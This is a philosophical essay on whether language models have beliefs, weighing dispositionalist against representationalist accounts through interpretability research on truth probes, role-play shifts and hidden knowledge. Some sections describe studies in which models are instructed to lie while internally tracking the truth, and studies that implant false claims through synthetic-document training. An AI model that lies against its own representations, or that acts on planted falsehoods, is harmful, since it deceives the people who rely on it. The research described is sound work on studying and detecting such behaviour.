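It doesn't take a conversation to move the mark. Schouten and colleagues measured how much a probe's verdict on a hypothesis changes when an irrelevant sentence comes before it, as a proportion of the change that a relevant premise produces:

$$E = \frac{|p(h; q') - p(h)|}{|p(h; q) - p(h)|}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probe's probability that the hypothesis is true, $q$ is the relevant premise and $q'$ is the irrelevant one. If $p(h)$ is 0.5 for the hypothesis alone, 0.8 after the relevant premise and 0.65 after the irrelevant one, $E$ is 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5. For a coherent believer, $E$ should be close to 0.

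One logistic probe on Llama 2-7B, trained on hypotheses without premises, scored 0.85 for unrelated premises and 0.89 for premises whose letters the researchers replaced at random. Training with premises lowered these scores to 0.56 and 0.43. No accurate probe at any layer ignored the premises, so Schouten and colleagues found no sign of a separate opinion that stays fixed across contexts. They conclude that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to models. However, the models they tested were small and are now old, and the probes may be partly responsible for the results.

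### What a representationalist can say

A representationalist should want some sensitivity to context. People change their beliefs when they learn something new, and a model that has just read that December falls in New York's winter should become more confident that the days are short then. But updating doesn't explain why random letters move the mark. It also fits poorly with an experiment in which Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. The mark went back and forth as the speakers took turns, and someone weighing the arguments would hardly change their mind with every speaker. A direct test would attribute the same claims about chakras to reliable and unreliable speakers. If the model is updating, the source's reliability should affect the mark more than whose turn it is.

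Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the model as playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. In support, they report that stories the model was openly telling as fiction moved the mark much less than conversations in which it had apparently taken a position. When they added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin moved back towards the factual answers, though not all the way.

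This reading lets the model keep its beliefs, but it implies that the truth direction isn't the belief relation. Someone who is acting still has their own beliefs, so a representationalist needs to find a state that stays the same when the role changes. Gurnee and colleagues found a hint of one when the word "fictional" appeared in Claude's workspace while it played another character. Researchers could check whether anything similar appears while a model is praising chakras, and whether it predicts which claims the model will take back after the role-play ends. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the role from sincere assertion, it is hard to say what the model believes apart from the role.

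Another reply draws on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view that beliefs are kept in separate stores. The weights don't change during a conversation, so any facts about chakras they held at the start are still there at the end. The conversation may just have made the model use a different store, as the driver in their example relied on an old belief about the bridge. One of Lampinen and colleagues' findings might fit this explanation. They pushed activations along a direction that normally made the model answer "yes" to questions about chakras, and after the conversation the same push made it answer "no". In the conversation about consciousness, though, the push worked as usual.

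A representationalist would have to specify the fragments in advance, because otherwise fragmentation could explain any result. They should be able to find the original verdict on chakras in the model while it is giving the opposite answer, and to predict which cues will bring that verdict back. Suppressing one verdict should also leave the other intact. Fixed weights aren't enough to establish fragmentation, because a dispositionalist can explain them just as easily by saying that the model keeps its disposition to answer correctly in ordinary circumstances and that the conversation has put it in unusual ones.

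### Kate's school

In 2016 Schwitzgebel said he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could point to the structure someone has when they believe their daughter is at school. The propositional probes come closest to finding such a structure. If a model read about Schwitzgebel's daughter Kate, the probes might find the pattern that connects her with JFK Elementary. But the model would presumably form the same pattern on reading "Suppose Kate is at JFK Elementary", so the pattern alone can't be the belief. The truth direction might help distinguish belief from supposition, but it also marks claims that are true only in a fiction and can reverse when the model takes on a role.

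To meet his condition for even one belief in a model, researchers would have to find the content and the mark together, show that the combination recurs whenever the model relies on the fact, whatever the topic or the role it is playing, and show that removing the combination removes the believer's dispositions. Nobody has done this, and no published edit to a model's weights comes close. His 2022 condition, that Mandelbaum's whole theory should prove right, is even further from being met, because models provide so little support for Discreteness and because what they store seems less like sentences than like a readiness to move from one concept to another.

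The evidence weakens one of Schwitzgebel's illustrations in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, the comparison with deep learning systems that are hard to interpret. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can now find a representation of Texas in the steps leading to its answer, Austin. If they replace it with a representation of another state, the answer changes. Defenders of Schwitzgebel's bet against representationalism can no longer cite language models as minds without readable parts, and have to argue instead that those parts aren't beliefs.

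## Cases where a model's inner states and its behaviour disagree

When a model internally represents a sentence as true, asserts it and relies on it, both theories allow that it has something like a belief. The theories differ only when the inner state or the behaviour occurs without the other. Researchers have found or produced several such cases in language models, though none is clear-cut.

A representationalist will usually say that the model has the belief but can't access it, like the driver who had stored the email about the bridge. A dispositionalist can reply that the disposition is masked. A glass packed in foam won't break when dropped, but it is still fragile, because the foam protects the glass without changing it. The dispositionalist can also reply that the model fits only part of the profile of a believer, and so is an in-between case.

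### Measuring belief*

Schwitzgebel's belief* doesn't require experience. Its conditions concern how consistently and stably a model affirms P, relies on it and draws conclusions from it. Researchers could measure all of this, but he doesn't say how consistent or stable a model must be. People are inconsistent too, and he thinks an attribution of belief* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

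Besides the confusion about the periodic table, the failures he reported in March 2025 included ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferring waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. A person with no firm opinion might do the same. Newer models are more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged ten moral scenarios, each worded in two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine scenarios, though ten scenarios are too few for a precise rate.

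Smolin and Wilder's experiments are much larger. A weak model might put the chance of an event at 60 per cent and then turn down a bet on it at two to one, but they found far fewer such mismatches in the most capable models. They also fitted a rule for turning a degree of belief into a decision on two of their three subject areas, and it still predicted the best models' decisions well in the third. But they found that a model's degree of belief can shift a good deal while it reasons, so two runs of the same model may end up believing* different things, which complicates the question of who has the belief*.

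So the best current models come close to meeting the conditions on well-known facts and on judgements like these, but they do less well on obscure facts.

### The maker of the Volvo B58

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model strongly favoured "BMW" and never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet a probe reading its activations ranked "Volvo Buses" and the other correct answer above all the wrong ones.

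Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in terms of such rankings. If $A$ is the set of correct answers to a question, $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones and $S$ a way of scoring them, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\big|\{(a,b) \in A \times B : S(a) > S(b)\}\big|}{|A|\,|B|}$$

The question about the bus has two correct and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs:

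| Answer | Probability of giving it | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

They did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model hadn't produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples, they added it to the list by hand. On average the probe measured 40 per cent more knowledge than the best outward measure. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model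 had never produced it in the 1,000 samples.

The probe might have been detecting something other than knowledge, but it wasn't just detecting what a model was likely to say. That was an obvious possibility, because its examples of correct answers in training were the models' own first choices. However, the probe didn't rank the answers that the model never gave near the bottom, as it would have if it had only learned to detect likely answers.

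The probe can rank an answer first without marking it as true. Its scores are probabilities that an answer is correct, and it gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. Someone who thought both answers were more likely wrong than right wouldn't believe that Volvo made the bus, even if they thought BMW was a worse guess. The perfect score of 8/8 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for a representationalist who takes a belief to be a content marked as true.

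Suppose, though, that the mark had been strong. A representationalist would say that the belief was present but retrieval had failed, and Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A dispositionalist would look at the middle column, where the model is disposed to agree when someone suggests "Volvo Buses" but equally disposed to agree with "BMW Group". It has some of the dispositions of someone who believes Volvo made the bus and some of those of someone who believes BMW did, so it is an in-between case. If it answered correctly whenever the question mentioned a bus, it would be more natural to say that the BMW engine had been masking a disposition it already had.

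Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for such differences between contexts in larger models, without using probes. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the preceding text of the article. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions correctly, two asking where Oasis first played and two asking who first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning first, and 11 or 12 per cent when they could reason.

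In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they had missed, but no more than 20 per cent of the missed facts that weren't encoded. The idea of blocked access would explain this difference, since a longer search should recover stored facts but do little for facts that aren't stored. Dispositionalism gives no particular reason to expect it. But Calderon and colleagues define encoding by what a model does when it sees the right text, so they found that one disposition predicts another. They suggest that much of what looks like hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context.

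The two views would really conflict if a probe marked an answer as true but no wording, hint or amount of reasoning could get the model to give it. The representationalist could say that the model believed the answer, while the dispositionalist would have almost no grounds for saying so. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording for each question, so their 9 per cent may include many answers that the model would give if the question were worded better.

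### Told to lie

When a model lies, its words should disagree with its inner state. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, gave Llama-2-70b-chat easy statements to label as true or false and told it either to be honest or to lie. Its answers were more than 95 per cent correct with the best honest instructions and often less than 5 per cent correct with the best lying ones. A confused model would get about half right. To be wrong so reliably, Llama has to work out the right answer and give the other one, so its behaviour alone is good evidence that it has kept track of the truth.

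Campbell and colleagues then looked for where in the model the answer was reversed. In the early and middle layers, some truth probes trained on the honest runs were also about 90 per cent accurate on the lying runs. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell, in some cases to 10 per cent. This suggests that the model first estimates whether a statement is true and then reverses the result. To test this, they copied the outputs of 46 attention heads, fewer than one in a hundred, from an honest run into a lying one. The model's accuracy on statements about science rose from 4.4 to 83 per cent, compared with 96.2 per cent in the honest run. Copying the outputs from a lying run into an honest one lowered accuracy to 19.5 per cent. The same heads had less effect on some other subjects, such as inventions, where the lying model's accuracy reached only 40.2 per cent after copying, about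 half the honest score.

Models differ in how well they lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on simple statements. An instruction to deceive cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 97 to 10 per cent, but that of a Mistral model only from 96 to 92. The accuracy of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, fell to 49 per cent, about what guessing would give, so it had apparently stopped giving the right answer without consistently giving the wrong one. Long and colleagues argue that the factual signal survives the instruction and that later layers change the answer. Their probes don't establish this, because they trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the model's answer. If a model reverses every answer, a probe that predicts its answers also predicts the truth once the labels are swapped.

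A model instructed to lie needs access to the truth in order to avoid it, so "belief present, access blocked" doesn't describe it correctly. A representationalist should say that the model believes the truth and that the instruction affects how it gets from that belief to its answer. A dispositionalist can also say that the model believes the truth, since someone who denies there is beer in the fridge to keep it for themselves still fits the dispositional profile of a believer. On this account, the instruction masks only the disposition to say what is true, and the model's other dispositions should remain. The model should tell the truth once the instruction is withdrawn, and should still rely on the truth in tasks the lie doesn't concern. One-word answers provide little evidence about either prediction.

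The instructions that Campbell and colleagues classed as lying included one to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. A model that follows it isn't lying, because it is using the two words with their meanings swapped. A liar would give the same answers, so a dispositionalist has to look at what else the model would do, such as what it would say if asked whether it had misled anyone.

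The representationalist better predicts what researchers would find inside a lying model. If a lie starts from a belief, there should be an honest state earlier in the model, and letting that state determine the output should restore honest answers. Dispositionalism is compatible with this result but would also have been compatible with its absence. The same reasoning leaves the representationalist with less to say about role-play. When a conversation about chakras changed which statements Gemma represented as true, Lampinen and colleagues found the change in the earliest layers from which they could decode truth reliably, about a third of the way through the model. They found no earlier layer that kept the original representation while later ones reversed it. The two experiments used different models and methods, but so far only the lying model has an internal state that is an obvious candidate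 for a belief at odds with its output.

### Cakes baked at 450°F

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and check whether everything else about the model changes to match. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured generality, robustness and internal representations together. Some claims were plausible, such as that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. To implant the claims, they tried a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and training on 40,000 artificial documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

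To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the implanted claim without mentioning it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Prompted and document-trained models used the implanted claims in these tasks, except for many of the absurd claims, while the edited models mostly did not use them.

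To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had been trained on a false claim and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models mostly maintained it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made hardly any difference to a second document-trained model, Qwen3-32B.

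In both kinds of model, a standard truth probe classified the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false for most claims, including in prompted models that would abandon the claim under pressure. Those prompted models had the inner mark of belief but lacked stability, which is part of a believer's dispositional profile. A representationalist can say that the prompted model believed the claim and then changed its mind. The dispositionalist will call it an in-between case, but should be careful about how much weight to give this test. Belief* has to be stable only until new evidence arrives, and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind, so a person who gives up a false belief after four rounds of debate did hold it before the debate.

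Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims by each method, added 20 ordinary facts, and looked for any direction that separated the false claims from the rest. Such a direction picked out most of the false claims. For the document-trained model, it missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The paper cautions that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief", so this result alone doesn't entitle a representationalist to conclude that the model didn't believe the claims the probe caught. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of that. On either theory, the difference matters only if the model uses it.

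The model trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, then called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would presumably credit the model with two beliefs in separate stores, and Schwitzgebel with in-between believing. Reading the truth probe during each task could show whether internal evidence adds anything to the behavioural evidence. If the probe's score for the law was high during the problem and low during the criticism, it would only match the behaviour and couldn't settle what the model believed. If the score was high in both, the representationalist would have a definite verdict where the dispositionalist has a mixed one, but would have to explain why the model called the law false.

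### Probes and answers in sixteen models

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how stable probes and answers were in sixteen open models. They used statements that are neither true nor false because they are about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." To test the probes, they retrained them with these statements labelled as true and counted how many factually true statements the new probes no longer accepted. To test the answers, they put 100 of the invented statements before a factually true one and asked the model whether that last statement was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when the model accepted the true statement without the invented ones but not with them.

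The first two columns of figures below show their reported retractions as a share of all true statements. The other two, calculated from their counts, show retractions as a share of the true statements that the probe or the model had initially accepted.

| Subject | Probes, of all truths | Answers, of all truths | Probes, of accepted truths | Answers, of accepted truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 36.3% | 2.3% | 59% |
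| Medical uses of drugs | 4.5% | 27.1% | 5.8% | 66% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 21.4% | 47% | 53% |

The result for cities looks like an example of stable beliefs that the models can't reliably access. A representationalist could say that the models never stopped believing where Surat is and that the invented statements affected only what they said. A dispositionalist could reply that a belief hardly counts as one if it disappears from more than half of a model's answers after some invented statements about Norminsk.

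Neither conclusion follows, because the two tests measure different things. When Dies and colleagues retrained a probe, they changed only the labels, and the model's activations stayed the same. The low figure therefore shows that a probe can accept statements about invented cities and still accept nearly all the truths about real ones. It doesn't show that the model would still mark those truths as true after a hundred invented statements. Testing that would require putting the invented statements in the prompt and applying the original probe. The models were also fairly small and did poorly on the multiple-choice format. Even without any invented statements, they accepted only 61 per cent of the truths about cities and about 40 per cent of the others.

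The probe and answer results agree on one point. In every subject, familiar fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, caused fewer retractions than pure invention.

A better link between the inside and the outside comes from *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, which reports on 12 models. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly and yet find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible too, which makes the second belief more fragile. To measure this, the researchers used a probe to estimate how probable the model takes P to be given each other claim $x$ that it doesn't reject. The stability of P is the proportion of those claims that leave its probability above a threshold $t$:

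$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\big|\{x : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}\big|}{\big|\{x\}\big|}$$

If 88 out of 100 such claims leave P above the threshold, P's stability is 0.88. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among claims that a model supported about equally strongly, the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3 per cent). An inner measurement taken before any challenge thus predicts how a model will behave when challenged, and does so better than the strength of the belief alone. A representationalist can count that as a success for examining inner states. But the measurement predicts the stability of the model's answers, which Schwitzgebel already includes in belief*, so he can use it as evidence of what the model is disposed to do.

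### An invented case with numbers

The real cases lack some useful measurements, so this hypothetical case includes them. Let P be the statement that a museum is closed on Mondays. Researchers ask a model whether P is true in 100 different conversations, and it says yes in 20 of them. They also give it 100 tasks in which P matters, such as planning a long weekend, and it relies on P in 70 of them. A truth probe gives P an average score of 0.9 in both the conversations and the tasks.

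A representationalist who trusts the probe will say that the model believes P, and that its planning has access to the belief while its direct answers usually don't. The dispositionalist has to say how well the model fits the profile. If direct answers get a weight of $w$ and inferences the rest, the fit is

$$0.2w + 0.7(1 - w) = 0.7 - 0.5w$$

With equal weights this is 0.45, and it exceeds one half only if $w$ is below 0.4. The idea of belief doesn't fix $w$, and Schwitzgebel would not want a formula anyway. He would say that the model is an in-between believer. Someone can treat it as believing P when letting it plan the weekend, but not when relying on its direct answers.

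More detail could show whether the disposition to say yes is masked. Suppose that in 75 of the 100 conversations the user had insisted that the museum was open every day. If the model never said yes in those 75 but said yes in 20 of the other 25, its rate without the insistence was 80 per cent. The insistence would then mask the disposition, as the foam masks the glass's fragility. If the model said yes in 15 of the 75 and 5 of the 25, its rate was 20 per cent either way, and the insistence did not mask the disposition.

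Steering would test the representationalist's account. If one inner state produces both the answers and the plans, steering the model until the probe's score falls to 0.1 should make it assent to P and rely on P less often. It might rely on P in 15 tasks instead of 70, and assent to it on 5 questions instead of 20. If it still relied on P in 70 tasks, its planning would not be using the state that the probe detects, and the score of 0.9 might reflect a state the model doesn't use or an error in the probe.

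This is a real prediction, and it doesn't follow from calling the model an "in-between believer". But it comes from the hypothesis that one state produces both kinds of behaviour, and a dispositionalist can accept that hypothesis as an account of what underlies the dispositions. The two sides would then expect the same experimental results.

The verdicts still differ if the behaviour is the same but the probe's score is 0.1 from the start. The dispositionalist's verdict doesn't change. A representationalist who trusts the probe has to say that the model doesn't believe the museum is closed on Mondays, although it plans around the closure 70 times out of 100. Most representationalists would probably look for another representation of P instead. That is sensible, but it means using the model's behaviour to decide whether a probe has found its beliefs.

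### A table with every answer

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation with very little internal processing. Its programmers write a table of every sensible conversation up to a given length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine had no intelligence of its own, and that its replies showed only the intelligence of its programmers.

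Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible conversation. If just ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be $10^{100}$ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Language models don't work this way either, since they have a limited number of weights and must handle sentences that nobody has written before.

A dispositionalist who counts only behaviour has to accept that the machine believes there is beer in the fridge if the table makes it talk consistently as if there were. Schwitzgebel says behaviourist views imply the same about the balsa-wood being. On his own view, a machine with no experiences would be at best an in-between believer. It would still have belief*, because his conditions for language models concern what the system outputs and whether it enters states that lead to later outputs, and each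 place in the table is such a state. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to think belief requires more than dispositions.

The representationalist can deny that the machine believes anything, even though its table contains the sentence "there's beer in the fridge" many times, because the machine never uses any copy as a premise or combines it with anything else. But the representationalist then has to accept that two systems could say the same things in every possible conversation while only one of them had beliefs. Evidence like Smolin and Wilder's could then never settle whether a system believes something, however consistent its answers were. It could still be strong evidence, because any system that anyone can actually build has to produce consistent answers without storing them all in a table.

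### The right structure without the dispositions

Schwitzgebel describes the opposite case, a being with an architecture like ours but no aversion to plaid dungarees. A language model offers a more definite version. Suppose we take a model that believes the museum is closed on Mondays and alter its last layers so that they ignore the truth mark on any statement about the museum. The earlier layers compute exactly what they did before, and the probe still gives 0.9. But the model never says that the museum is closed, plans around the closure or draws conclusions from it.

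Many representationalists would deny that this state is a belief, because they require a belief to play the right role and it no longer plays any. They would agree with Schwitzgebel about the case, and Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use would give the same result. Others might say that the state is still a belief because it is of a kind that normally plays the role, just as a heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart. They have to accept that a system could have any number of beliefs that make no difference to what it would do in any situation.

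If someone restores the last layers, the model will immediately say that the museum is closed on Mondays, without having been told anything new. This is a difficulty for dispositionalists, because it seems odd to say that the model has just acquired the belief. Schwitzgebel allows that a paralysed person still believes things, because paralysis excuses the lack of behaviour and the person's experiences remain. If a model has no experiences, none of the dispositional profile remains once the behaviour is gone.

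The dispositionalist could say that the altered layers mask the disposition, as the foam does for the glass. But the altered layers are part of the model, whereas the foam is outside the glass. To decide that the layers hide the disposition rather than remove it, one has to know what the earlier layers are doing, and a superficialist isn't supposed to need such facts to say what a system believes. A superficialist can avoid this problem by counting only obstacles outside the system as masks, such as an instruction to lie or a user who insists that the museum is open, but must then accept that the model lost the belief when someone changed its last layers and regained it when they were restored.

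## Whether inner structure constitutes belief or only explains the dispositions

Premise 4 of the argument against dispositionalism is that if inner states explain a model's belief-like behaviour, then believing consists in having those states rather than the dispositions. Whether this follows depends on how a disposition relates to whatever underlies it. Philosophers have mostly debated that relation using examples of things without minds, such as glass.

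### A glass that never breaks

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. According to Crane's *Introduction* (1995) to a book-length debate about dispositions, a thing with a disposition would change, or bring about some change, under certain conditions. A fragile glass would break if someone dropped it. Its categorical base is the property that, together with the drop, would be enough to cause the break. Different fragile things can have different bases, such as irregular atomic structure or weak bonds between molecules (*Dispositions*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

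Gilbert Ryle thought that calling a glass fragile doesn't report any state of affairs, observable or hidden. Crane suggests a more cautious reading, on which "the glass is fragile" can be true without any other truth, such as one about molecules, making it true. For a follower of Ryle, a truth direction might help explain how a model answers correctly, but someone who says that the model believes Paris is in France isn't talking about the direction, even indirectly. This is hard to accept. An ordinary glass is fragile and a toughened one isn't, even if nobody ever drops either, and something about the glasses must make that so. Similarly, if two models would answer a question about Paris differently but nobody ever asks it, the difference must lie somewhere in their weights or design.

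David Armstrong identified the disposition with its base. He held that our concept of a mental state is the concept of a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", and that scientists discover which state that is. In people it is a brain state, so the belief is the brain state. In a model it could be an activation with a strong truth mark, if that activation brought about the right behaviour. Armstrong could therefore accept the first half of premise 4, that believing consists in having the inner state, but he would reject the second half, because for him having the state *is* having the disposition.

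Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argue that every disposition has a causal base, that the base is distinct from the disposition, and that the disposition itself causes nothing. Fragility can't be identical with both an irregular atomic structure and weak bonds, because those are not identical with each other. Prior and Jackson later described fragility as the property of having some property or other that would cause breaking. The base is enough to cause the break, so the fragility does not cause it. On this view, a model's truth mark would push it towards answering "TRUE", while the belief would be the more abstract fact that the model has some state or other that does such things.

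A truth mark is an odd candidate for a categorical base, though. The weak bonds are already in the glass while it sits in the cupboard, but a model computes activations only when it processes text. If the disposition is a readiness to say that Paris is in France, then asking the question is like dropping the glass, and the truth mark forms only afterward, as a crack forms before the glass breaks. The weights are there all along. The mark can belong to a base when it concerns something the model has read earlier in a conversation, because the model draws on those activations later. For the model's other beliefs, identifying the belief with the truth mark would confuse the disposition to give an answer with a step in producing it.

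### The causation dilemma in a model

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that if a disposition acts through its base, the base of a belief is either a hopeless jumble of neural states or a mental representation. In a language model, researchers can examine the whole base. Within any one model, a single set of weights and a single computation produce the answer "Paris", so the base isn't a jumble. But the base differs between models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 70-billion-parameter one have activation vectors of different lengths, so no direction in one is also a direction in the other. Both can still have *some* direction that separates true sentences from false ones and affects the model's answers. This describes the direction's role without specifying the numbers that make it up, much as "fragile" describes how a glass tends to behave without specifying its molecules.

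A dispositionalist can accept that believers share a common base. Bantegnie's *Dispositionalism and Realism* defends dispositionalism and suggests two tests of whether beliefs are real, natural properties. Psychologists could test whether the dispositions that make up a belief reliably occur together, and neuroscientists could test whether those dispositions have the same categorical base in all believers. A positive result on either test would satisfy Bantegnie. A truth mark common to all believers would therefore support his realism about beliefs, and he would still take them to be dispositions.

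The argument that a disposition causes nothing because its base already causes the behavior also threatens representationalists. Each answer a model gives follows from a long series of multiplications and additions. If a complete explanation at that level excluded every other cause, the truth mark would cause nothing either, and neither would the representation of Texas that leads from Dallas to Austin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism notes that this problem arises for any mental property that isn't the same type of property as those in physical laws. Representationalists do better with a looser idea of causation, on which the truth mark causes the answer because changing it changes the answer. But dispositions can be causes in that sense too. In an example Crane borrows from Hugh Mellor, cooling a twisted rod in liquid helium makes it brittle, and its becoming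 brittle makes it break.

### Explaining an answer by a belief

Some dispositionalists deny that beliefs are causes. Frances Egan argued in 1995 that they face a heavy burden of proof, because "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" looks just like "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". Bantegnie replies, as Schwitzgebel does, that "because" needn't be causal. A room gets colder because its air molecules have less kinetic energy, but the loss of energy is the drop in temperature rather than its cause. He adds that something can still cause a person to acquire a belief, and that dispositions are good for prediction, as when we predict that sugar will dissolve in water because it is soluble.

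Bantegnie's reply shows that the word "because" doesn't settle whether inner structure is the belief or only explains the dispositions. Steering experiments don't settle this either. They show that something inside a model affects its answers, and Bantegnie can accept this effect while denying that its cause is the belief.

A more familiar worry is that explanations by disposition are empty, but they can be informative when the disposition covers many kinds of behavior, as a belief does. Molière mocked the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Explaining a model's answer "Paris" by its disposition to say "Paris" would be just as bad if that answer were all we knew about the model. But if a model names Paris as the capital of France, we can also predict that it will book a hotel there when asked for one in the French capital. If it booked one in Lyon,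 we would doubt that it had understood the original question. We learn something from an explanation that connects these behaviors, though much less than we would from an account of the computation.

One disposition can also have different bases in different models. Suppose two models both answer "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One reaches the answer through a representation of Texas, and the other goes straight from Dallas to Austin. A dispositionalist can say that they believe the same thing. But the difference in base will probably lead to other differences in disposition. If a user says that Texas has moved its capital to Houston, the model that goes through Texas is more likely to change its answer. The dispositionalist can accommodate this by counting the difference as part of the two models' dispositional profiles. Still, cases in which the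 bases differ and every disposition is the same are likely to be rare.

These examples suggest that an explanation also tells us what something is when the same explanation holds in every case. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's principle that we learn what a thing is from the entities that explain it works for water because H₂O is the explanation in every sample. It doesn't work for fragility, since the weak bonds that explain why one thing breaks may be absent from another. Whether belief is more like water or fragility is partly an empirical question. If everyone and everything that believed P had the same kind of inner state, it would be tempting to call that state the belief. Schwitzgebel has conceded that a perfect theory of the architecture would weaken his case. Truth directions so far provide little evidence of a shared inner state, because the several families of models in which researchers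 have found them have broadly similar designs and learned from similar text.

### Being in a state or being the state

Functionalists have a version of this dispute among themselves. Suppose that pain is whatever state tends to result from injury and to cause wincing, and that in people this state is the stimulation of nerve fibres called C-fibres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes realizer functionalists, who identify human pain with C-fibre stimulation, from role functionalists, who identify pain with being in some state or other that plays this causal role. On the role functionalists' view, a Martian with quite different insides could also be in pain.

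The same distinction shows where the theories of belief separate. Let $D_1, \dots, D_n$ be the dispositions in the profile for believing P, and let $m$ be a model. For a dispositionalist, $m$ believes P if

$$D_1(m) \wedge \dots \wedge D_n(m)$$

or at least if enough of these are true. A role functionalist who thinks belief requires an inner state adds that one state is responsible for them all:

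$$\exists x\,\big[\,x \text{ is a state of } m \text{ that produces } D_1, \dots, D_n\,\big]$$

A realizer functionalist can accept this too, but says the belief is $x$ itself. Schwitzgebel's Ramsified definition also begins with "there is an $x$", but each $x$ in it may be a pattern of dispositions, so it doesn't require a single state underlying the whole profile.

Suppose the model in the museum example says the museum is closed on Mondays and plans around the closure, but entirely separate mechanisms produce its answers and its plans. The dispositionalist would say the model believes the museum is closed on Mondays. The role functionalist would have to deny this, or follow Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum and say the model has the belief twice, in separate stores. In most other cases, the two views would agree about who believes what.

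Premise 4 requires realizer functionalism or something close to it. A role functionalist wouldn't say that believing consists in having a truth-marked activation, because another model could have the same belief through a different state. Psychofunctionalists needn't accept the premise either, since many of them prefer the role version. They can instead reject dispositionalism because the role of belief includes facts about how a mind stores and retrieves information that don't show on the surface. That is a better argument than premise 4, but it rests on the laws of human psychology, and truth probes don't test whether models obey those laws.

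Realizer functionalism makes it clear how a belief can cause an action. Its drawback is that two models, or a model and a person, with different internal structures wouldn't strictly be in the same state when they both believed that Paris is in France. For pain, David Lewis suggested recognising a further property, "the attribute of having pain", that creatures with different internal structures can share. A realizer functionalist could say the same about belief. But the attribute of having a belief is just what role functionalists mean by believing, and it is close to what dispositionalists mean.

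### Where the surface ends

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) divides the dispositions that make up a belief into behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive ones. Cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter further mental states that we can't fully describe in terms of experience, such as new beliefs. He saw nothing circular in this because he wasn't trying to define beliefs without referring to other beliefs.

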